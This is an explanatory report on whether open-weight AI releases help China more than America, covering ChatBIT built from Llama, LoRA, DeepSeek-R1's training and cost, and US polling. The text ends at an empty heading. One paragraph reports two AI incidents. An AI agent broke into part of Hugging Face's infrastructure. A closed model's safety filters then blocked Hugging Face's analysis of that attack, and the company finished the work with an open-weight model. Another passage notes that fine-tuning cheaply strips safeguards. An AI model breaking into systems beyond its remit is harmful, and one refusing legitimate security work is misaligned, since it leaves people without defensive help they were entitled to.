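# Do open-weight AI releases help China and other US adversaries more than America?

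## What open weights are, and how to tell who gains from a release

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta and OpenAI have published such models in the United States, as have Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Americans disagree over whether releasing open-weight models helps or hurts their country's position. Some argue that it gives the models' abilities to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and other adversaries for free. Others argue that the rest of the world will build on free models wherever they come from, and that America gains influence if those models are American.

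### Weights and what people do with them

Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies the weights as the component that matters most for managing risk, because whoever has them can repurpose the model.

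The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. It can watch for misuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of this for copies that other people run.

Politicians, journalists and pollsters often call such models "open source", though the term strictly means more than releasing the weights. As Özcan and colleagues point out, many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. A military user does not need to rebuild it, but a rival laboratory training its own next model would probably learn more from the data and code, which developers usually withhold, than from the weights.

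Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task, such as answering medical questions or working in a local language. The result is a derivative model. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. American companies also make derivatives of Chinese models. Cursor, which sells coding software, built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot quoted in July 2026. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards at little cost.

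A laboratory distills a strong model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The laboratory doesn't need the strong model's weights, so withholding them does not fully protect the model. In the summer of 2026, some Trump administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of closed American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

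### Why nobody can recall a release

Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Once the files are on a public site, people download them and post them elsewhere, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

Some developers attach licences that forbid military use, but to enforce one in court, a developer has to discover the breach, identify who committed it and sue where a judgment will have some effect. A PLA laboratory can run a downloaded model on machines with no outside connection, which makes a breach harder to detect, and an American court ruling would have little effect on it. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, ruled out military use, but Chinese researchers with PLA ties still adapted a Llama model into a military chatbot, ChatBIT.

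*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Meta could not switch off Llama for all its users, even if the government ordered it to. The US government therefore has to control an open-weight model before publication, or control something other than the weights, such as the chips that run them.

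### Two questions that people run together

Whenever Congress discusses "open-source AI and China", two questions come up together, what American releases do for China and what Chinese releases do to America. People often use evidence on one to argue about the other.

American and Chinese releases have to be judged on different evidence, and they call for different remedies. A PLA institute's fine-tuning of Llama bears on whether Meta should publish its weights, while an American start-up's use of Kimi to save money bears on whether Washington should discourage Chinese models. Forbidding Meta to publish would not stop Americans from using Kimi, and sanctions on Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would not stop the PLA from using Llama. The remedies are connected in one way, because if American companies stopped publishing, American users who want open weights would have mainly Chinese models to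 choose from.

The second question also has several parts. American Action Forum lists worries about data privacy, dependence on Chinese suppliers and use in sensitive settings. The privacy worry is the easiest to answer, since a company can run a Chinese model on its own computers. The China technology specialist Samm Sacks argued, in remarks that Semafor reported in July 2026, that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Controlling the server does not settle the worry about dependence, or rule out the chance that a model has flaws its user cannot see. Some of the alarm is about what the models can do, whoever uses them. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, called it "highly alarming" that a Chinese open-weight model could reportedly match leading American ones at certain cybersecurity tasks.

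### Three things to weigh

Judging whether an American release helps China *more* than America means comparing what a rival gains from it with what America gains at home and in influence in third countries. People most often misjudge the rival's gain, because they count everything the rival does with the model. They should count only the difference between what the rival has with the release and what it would have had without it.

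Suppose an American company is about to publish a model that a rival's engineers would need twelve months to match on their own.

- If no equal model is available anywhere, the release saves the rival twelve months.
- If an equal Chinese model is due for publication in three months, the release saves three.
- If an equal Chinese model is already there to download, the release saves almost nothing, even if the rival's army adopts the American model the same afternoon.

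In each case, the release saves the rival the time it would have spent building the model itself or waiting for someone else's, whichever is shorter. The same decision by the same company can therefore be harmful one year and nearly harmless a few years later.

This calculation can understate what a rival gains. Even if China already has an equal model, the American one may still help if it is better at one task that matters, or comes with a paper from which the rival's engineers can learn a new method. The calculation can also overstate the gain, because a rival that can distil closed models was never really twelve months behind. A harder problem is that the equal Chinese model may owe part of its quality to earlier American releases. In that case, its existence shows only that one more release would do America little harm now, not that the earlier releases did none.

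Open-weight releases help America at home through research, cheaper products and defence. American Action Forum cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and estimated that switching could have saved consumers and businesses $24.8 billion in 2025. The telecoms company AT&T runs about a quarter of its AI work on open models and expects the share to reach 80 per cent. Users also benefit from controlling their own copy of a model. When an agent running on OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safety filters blocked the work. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese firm.

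That last detail and AT&T's use of some Chinese models show that these gains come from open weights of any origin. If China's gain is measured by what a release adds, America's must be too, and an American release adds little for a user who would have done just as well with Qwen. It adds most where a Chinese model is not acceptable, most obviously in defence, since some government departments already forbid Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* treats the argument over open models as a test of how rules for a commercial market can affect defence production.

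Open releases may also slow AI development in America. Some critics call open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that investors have less reason to fund the next model when anyone can get a good one for free. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this claim as a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models.

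Open releases also affect whose models third countries use. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a leading model, Just Security argued in August 2026, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models, and if American companies stop publishing theirs, they will adapt Chinese ones, while China's own progress will be no slower. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how wide adoption of Chinese models can lead to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

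Both sources sound too certain about how much influence a supplier gains this way. A ministry that has downloaded a model has no obligation to its developer, and the developer cannot cut off its access, for the same reason that Meta cannot recall Llama. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of any influence the developer has, which must come from the next version, the software and chips that work best with the model, and the technical standards that develop around it.

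### Where the main parties stand

China hawks in Congress want to restrict releases. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the proposed ENFORCE Act, which would have authorised export controls on AI models, necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", as Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* reports. Meta lobbied against the bill. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended open release by pointing to the safety record of open-source software such as Linux, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* finds that comparison misleading. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants no special limits on open models, a position its co-founder Marc Andreessen set out in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.

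David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has argued that regulation could cause America to lose its AI lead to China, and he helped write the 2025 AI Action Plan, which encourages American open models. OpenAI keeps its best models closed but released two open-weight models in August 2025, presenting them as a way to spread AI on democratic terms. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights and has pressed for tighter export controls on chips. Nathan Lambert, an American open-source researcher, started the ATOM Project in 2025 to call for well-funded American open models, arguing that researchers were coming to rely on Chinese ones.

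The sides have changed as the second question has displaced the first. In 2026 the debate is largely about Chinese models, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed a letter with more than 230 other companies and organisations opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

### What Americans tell pollsters

There are few polls of Americans on open-sourcing AI, and they are old. Most had one sponsor, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that TIME says advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development.

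The earliest poll is AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov questioned 1,118 voters for it in September 2023, and they opposed open-sourcing powerful models by 47 per cent to 23. AIPI said it had simplified the question because most people would not know what weights are.

A second AIPI survey, of 1,053 people on 3 May, most likely in 2024, found 56 per cent against and 15 per cent in favour, with Republicans 74 to 5 against. It described open-source models as ones whose code is public, whereas this report is about models whose weights are public. Respondents then read that supporters want to spread the benefits of AI widely, and that opponents fear "bad actors" building biological weapons. The question did not mention China, but the two just before it were about Chinese companies' use of American cloud computing and exporting models to China, so respondents had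 Chinese access fresh in mind.

Only one poll made respondents choose between limiting Chinese access and something like openness. In July 2024, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people whether they preferred more secure models that protect against Chinese competition or less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents favored keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points (Robertson 2024, *What voters want on AI from Trump*). The question described the free-speech models as less secure, so anyone who thinks open models are just as safe had no answer to pick.

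Support for export bans is broader and steadier. In the May survey, 64 per cent would have made it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries and 13 per cent would not. TIME reported 63 to 14 from 1,040 people in late June 2024, and AIPI (2025) found 63 to 15 among 1,228 people in January 2025. The sponsor's leanings do not seem to explain this, because a poll for the industry group TechNet, covered in Axios' *Americans see AI as competitive advantage* (2024), found 62 per cent in favour of banning exports of AI products to hostile countries. Publishing weights amounts to exporting them to everyone, so such a ban, read literally, would cover open releases. Probably few respondents realised this. The May and January versions of the question mention open source only in the last sentence of the opponents' case, after a warning about terrorists.

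The newest surveys no longer include questions on open models. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 64 per cent supported limits on sharing AI "software and hardware" with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 per cent opposed them. Voters also ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies above developers' freedom to innovate, by 71 per cent to 17. The split on a similar question in January 2025 was 52 to 27, but the 2026 version added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the first option, which may explain part of the rise. A week after the June survey, AIPI (2026) surveyed 1,023 likely voters and found two-thirds in favour of keeping powerful AI from adversaries and 21 per cent in favour of faster innovation.

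Mentioning a foreign rival can change poll answers substantially. Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans favoured developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53 per cent did when the question supposed that other countries had built them first. The effect has limits. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 Change Research survey chose stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead over China.

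None of the three AIPI questionnaires, from May, January 2025 and June 2026, mentioned that Chinese companies publish strong models, although the added gain from an American release now depends largely on that fact. The closest evidence on willingness to use those Chinese models is a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 AI users worldwide by the consultancy Artificial Analysis. Jiang reports in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* that 71 per cent of the American respondents were willing to adopt them, though more than half of the Americans and Europeans would do so only on servers outside Chinese control. People who already use AI are more receptive to such models than voters in general.

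## Meta's Llama and the Chinese military researchers who adapted it

On 1 November 2024 Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers had made a chatbot, ChatBIT, from Llama. Two of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the other four at universities in Beijing. They wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and give reliable answers to people making operational decisions. In their June 2024 paper, they listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as possible later uses, but did not say whether any unit had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters could not confirm the chatbot's capabilities. Meta called the use unauthorised.

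### What the ChatBIT test measured

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing chatbots invent too many facts for intelligence analysts to rely on. To build ChatBIT, the researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned Llama on them. ChatBIT's answers to military questions scored higher on four standard measures than those of Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot also built from Llama.

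| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences in the chatbot's answer that also occur in a reference answer | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words that the two answers share | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words that they share | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order | 1.59 |

None of these measures tests whether an answer is true. If the reference answer is "the laboratory finished the radar in 2019", a chatbot that writes the same sentence with "2009" gets nearly full marks, while one that gives the right year in different words scores low. Fine-tuning on military dialogues also teaches a model the usual wording of such answers, which can raise its scores even if its answers are no more accurate. A lead of two or three points over a general-purpose chatbot is therefore weak evidence of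 military value.

In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung (2024) relays two examples that the researchers themselves picked for the paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese concept for rating weapons more fully than Vicuna did.

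Press coverage made ChatBIT sound stronger than it was, partly because of two mistakes. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers used the Llama 2 model that Meta released in February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B", using the first model's name. Cheung also says Llama 2, yet cites the February 2023 paper on the first Llama. Reuters may have corrected itself, since OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, which reproduces the story, has "an earlier" in that passage. If the base was the first Llama, it was 16 months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared.

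The other mistake is naming GPT-4 as the model Vicuna was compared with. Reuters wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4", and Cheung likewise compares Vicuna with GPT-4. The figure comes from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the university team's announcement of the model. The team compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker model at the time, by putting 80 questions to both and having GPT-4 mark the answers. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

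### Why adapting a model is cheap

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, used to train most language models. This comparison is misleading because fine-tuning builds on what the base model has already learned. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned a Llama model on only about 70,000 conversations, which took a day on eight chips, or 192 chip-hours, and cost about $300. Training that Llama model had taken 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many.

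Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper still. Cheung lists it among the techniques that Chinese researchers used to adapt Llama for military work, and cites the ChatBIT paper for it. LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small correction to them. Many layers of the 13-billion-weight Llama are grids of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers. Fine-tuning one such layer, *W*, in the ordinary way means adjusting all of them:

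5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400

LoRA trains two thin grids instead. One, *B*, has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and the other, *A*, has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid, which the researchers add to the original:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The researchers therefore train far fewer numbers:

(5,120 × 8) + (8 × 5,120) = 81,920

That is about 0.3 per cent of the layer. The 8 is the "rank" of the correction. Doubling the rank to 16 doubles the count and allows a more complicated correction, but adapting a capable model to a new subject often needs only a simple one. The method mainly saves memory, because a computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight it trains.

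A small team can therefore put an American model to military use without much money or anyone's permission. But the same figures suggest that the first Llama saved China very little. At the rate LMSYS paid, 135,000 chip-hours would cost about $210,000, or about $700,000 without its discount for using spare cloud capacity. Data, engineers and failed attempts would add to that. The PLA could afford the total, though a university group might not be able to.

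### Radar jamming and other experiments

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned defence company, tried Llama 2 in simulated air combat. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the settings for jamming an enemy's radar, while other software, trained by trial and error, adjusted the jamming as the enemy manoeuvred. The combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers devise reward scores to give software feedback on its performance, so a 25 per cent higher score does not mean that 25 per cent more jamming worked, even in the simulation. Cheung does not report a test with a Chinese model in Llama's place, which would be needed to judge how much Meta's release added.

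Cheung also describes research at the arms maker NORINCO into using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises, and work in the city of Yueqing on police uses such as summarising incident reports. The article's heading describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the text covers studies and a simulation.

These papers probably don't show everything. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools with generative AI models, including some from foreign companies.

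### Whether Chinese laboratories rose on Llama

Chinese researchers complained that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and had too little military information. The ChatBIT researchers could have used a Chinese model instead by the time their paper came out. The start-up 01.AI had released Yi-34B in November 2023, and said it beat every other open model, including the largest Llama, in Chinese and English. But if Yi-34B was made from Llama, it would be weak evidence that China could do without Meta.

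In a February 2024 article on China's dependence on American technology, the New York Times reported that "some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama" and that 01.AI had then trained the system on new data. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, replied that the newspaper had misread an online discussion in which a Hugging Face user asked 01.AI to rename two components of its Yi-34B model so that software written for Llama 2 would work with it.

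The models did share an architecture, which specifies the calculations a model performs and their order. But an architecture contains no weights, so two companies can use the same one, train on different text and end up with different models. The architecture wasn't really Meta's, either. EleutherAI traces its parts to earlier published research, much of it from Google, and one of them, a method for keeping track of word order, came from a Chinese company in 2021. Meta did not release its training data or the code for training from scratch.

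01.AI's own account, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, matches EleutherAI's. The company says it trained the Yi models from scratch on three trillion tokens, using Llama's architecture but not its weights. It also thanks the Llama community for reducing "the efforts required to build from scratch". So 01.AI did gain something from Meta, chiefly tools that already worked with the Yi models. That is much less than the Times implied, though EleutherAI's reply covers only 01.AI, not the rest of China's AI industry.

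### The case for publishing anyway

In an open letter in July 2024, before the ChatBIT story broke, Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. He reasoned that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are not set up to prevent such thefts. He concluded that China would get the closed models anyway, while smaller American organisations and allies went without.

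A stolen model is probably worth less to China than a published one, but the argument depends on the two being worth the same. Spies have reason to share a stolen model with only a few people, whereas anyone at a Chinese university can download a published one, and most of the researchers behind ChatBIT worked at universities. If theft is as easy as Zuckerberg says, companies also have reason to guard their weights better.

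The letter also argues that if everyone has similar models, governments and companies with more computing power can restrain bad actors who have less. This may be true of criminals, but China has plenty of computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME, "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent." He expected the most authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama.

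In November 2024, the month of the ChatBIT report, Meta made Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, an exception to its ban on military use. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Oracle, for example, was using Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg expected a worldwide standard for open AI models to emerge, as had happened with Linux and Android, whether or not America took part. He wanted that standard to be American because it would become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing and finance.

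The military examples offer little support for open release, because Meta could have licensed Llama privately to Oracle and Scale AI without also making it available to the PLA. Clegg's point about standards is stronger, since a model is unlikely to become a worldwide standard if most of the world can't get it. The request to rename Yi-34B's components shows that Llama was already becoming a standard in 2023, when 01.AI, a Chinese company, had a practical reason to follow Meta's conventions. Following them didn't necessarily give Meta or Washington any say over what 01.AI did.

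The venture capital firm a16z argues that official suspicion of open models helped China take the lead in them. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) say in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They say that talk of restrictions after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 "likely" discouraged American developers from releasing open models.

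Such talk plausibly put some developers off, but it is hard to show how many. The proposals that Ramaswamy and Perault describe, such as a Senate plan to license AI developers, did not pass. The Biden administration's review of open weights ended without recommending restrictions. Chinese companies may have taken the lead mainly because they released good models often.

### What Meta publishes now

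Meta's retreat from openness is also hard to blame on Washington. In 2025, when the Trump administration was already promoting open models, Zuckerberg wrote in a manifesto that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* He gave safety as the reason. Meta kept the weights closed when it launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*.

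Meta partly reversed course in August, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that needs less computing power. *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (eWeek, 2026) reported that a version of Muse Spark would follow. In an essay that Fortune (2026) quoted, Zuckerberg wrote that American open models should be "the best globally" and asked for hurdles holding them back to be removed.

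Meta released the open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights and runs on two desktop Apple computers, and that Meta's licence lets many developers use it for free. Three days earlier, *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which Meta offers through its own online service.

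Meta now publishes good models while keeping its best ones closed. A PLA institute could run Muse Spark Open without a data centre, but it can already download stronger Chinese models, so the release adds little to what China has. A third country's ministry that cares only about quality also has little reason to choose it over those models.

### "China builds its own anyway"

When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Meta answered that an "outdated" version of Llama mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Evidence from 2025 mostly supports this. That October, Reuters described a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents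 from a six-month period requesting DeepSeek-based tools. Jamestown had shared its findings with Reuters before publication, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

PLA researchers praised DeepSeek for running on Huawei's chips and reducing China's dependence on Western suppliers. Llama could not offer the same independence.

The PLA wants these models for a wide range of work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite requests for DeepSeek-based systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and support "psychological attack". Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

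It is unclear how much of this the PLA has put to use. Its procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen that name DeepSeek are a tiny share. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were experiments. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese military experts have warned that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones and that its V3 model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

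China's own models also depend partly on American technology. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and reportedly distilled American models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with Qwen-32B and a model it called "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek has published a 70-billion-weight model made by fine-tuning Llama. If the laboratory meant that model, the PLA was still using Meta's work.

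In July 2026 Reuters reported on a review of more than 80 papers and patents about distillation for military purposes, including distillation from closed American models. Withholding weights therefore does not prevent distillation, which weakens the case against publishing them. The review also shows that some Chinese military researchers still find American models worth copying, long after China had strong ones of its own. Closed developers can look for distillation, though, and block the accounts responsible. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that a16z also signed, asks the government to use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models, rather than broad limits on techniques that other developers need.

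Russia, Iran and North Korea have no AI laboratories to match China's, so the argument that adversaries will build their own models anyway is weak for them. They would gain more than China from an American release if it were the only good model available. But they can download Chinese models as easily as American ones, and as long as Chinese companies keep publishing the strongest open weights, withholding a weaker American model denies them little.

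## DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese open models that followed

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), largely because investors thought AI companies would need fewer chips. Demand for AI chips did not fall over the next 18 months.

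### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed.

The next step was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. DeepSeek's researchers describe it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They gave V3's base model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with one right result and programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the software compared each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the other answers:

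advantage = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (The real scheme also rewarded correct layout.) The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

- Right answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the model more likely to write answers like its correct ones and less likely to write answers like its wrong ones. Nobody has to show it how to reason. The first resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on a mathematics competition for American school pupils from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work.

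R1-Zero's output also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. For R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples and finished with a round of training for helpfulness and safety. They also distilled R1 into six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama, by fine-tuning them on the same 800,000 examples.

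### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure is for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long texts and 5,000 for the final stage:

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 chip-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

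The $2 is an assumed hourly rent. The sum excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek points out, earlier research and test runs. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of that number.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is believable for the training run it describes. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and the amount of its training text that the run should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), so DeepSeek was efficient. But people often compared its spending for that one run with the billions that American companies spend in total.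 Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

### What R1 owed to America

| American input | What DeepSeek used | Would withholding American weights have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Google's transformer design, and a training method that simplifies one from OpenAI | No |
| Open weights | Llama, for two of the six smaller models | Yes, but R1 itself would be the same |
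| Outputs of closed models | OpenAI answers found on web pages; OpenAI alleges deliberate distillation as well | No |
| Nvidia chips | 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1 | No |

DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages in its training text contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". Its researchers say they did not deliberately add machine-written text to the base model's training data. For R1's later stages, they describe examples made with DeepSeek's own models and human annotators. Outsiders cannot check these claims because DeepSeek did not publish the data.

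The chips mattered most, because DeepSeek needed thousands of Nvidia processors to train V3. It could have left out the two Llama versions without changing R1, so R1 is poor evidence that Meta's releases built up a Chinese rival.

### How Americans read R1

Amodei thought V3 was the real achievement and that R1 largely repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models, which he counted as another factor of two, so it would have been "on trend" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as year-old American models. He argued that companies spend such savings on bigger models and that the leading models of 2026 and 2027 would need millions of chips. He therefore thought export controls on chips mattered more after R1 than before.

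Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed that chips were the constraint. He said in 2024 that money was not the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as proof that controls cannot completely stop a country from building near-leading models. The two claims can both be true. Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips, and the H800s that DeepSeek used were legal to sell to China until October 2023. He also expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly, but Chinese companies were still close behind in the summer of 2026.

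The essay hardly discusses DeepSeek's decision to give R1 away. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei talked about DeepSeek's willingness to produce information on biological weapons. That July he told the Big Technology podcast that open source was a "red herring" in AI, because what matters is how good a model is and somebody still has to pay to run it. This is a fair description of competition between companies, but it leaves out what matters to a government, which is that nobody can recall an open model after its release.

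OpenAI responded to DeepSeek in two ways that are hard to reconcile, seeking restrictions on Chinese models while moving towards open weights itself. In January 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not publish that evidence. Two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. In March, in a submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled", compared it with Huawei and proposed that allied countries ban Chinese models that put privacy and security at risk. In August it released two open-weight models of its own.

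Distillation probably contributed less to R1 than OpenAI's supporters suggested. Users of o1 saw its final answers but not its full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the reasoning, and R1-Zero's training method does not require another model's outputs. OpenAI's models more plausibly contributed to V3, at least through text they had generated that ended up in V3's web training data.

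Advocates of open models said R1 vindicated them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that R1 showed open models overtaking closed ones, and that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from Meta's PyTorch and Llama. Marc Andreessen of a16z called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world". Speaking to investors, Zuckerberg repeated Meta's argument for an American open standard.

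R1 matched o1 but did not overtake it, and Llama contributed little to R1. LeCun was right about the role of open research. R1 also showed how quickly people adopt a good free model, which supports Zuckerberg's case for offering American ones. But a reason to compete with Chinese releases does not show that earlier American releases did the US no harm, and LeCun's remark about Llama, if taken at face value, would support the view that American releases helped China.

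### Kimi K3 and the gap that remains

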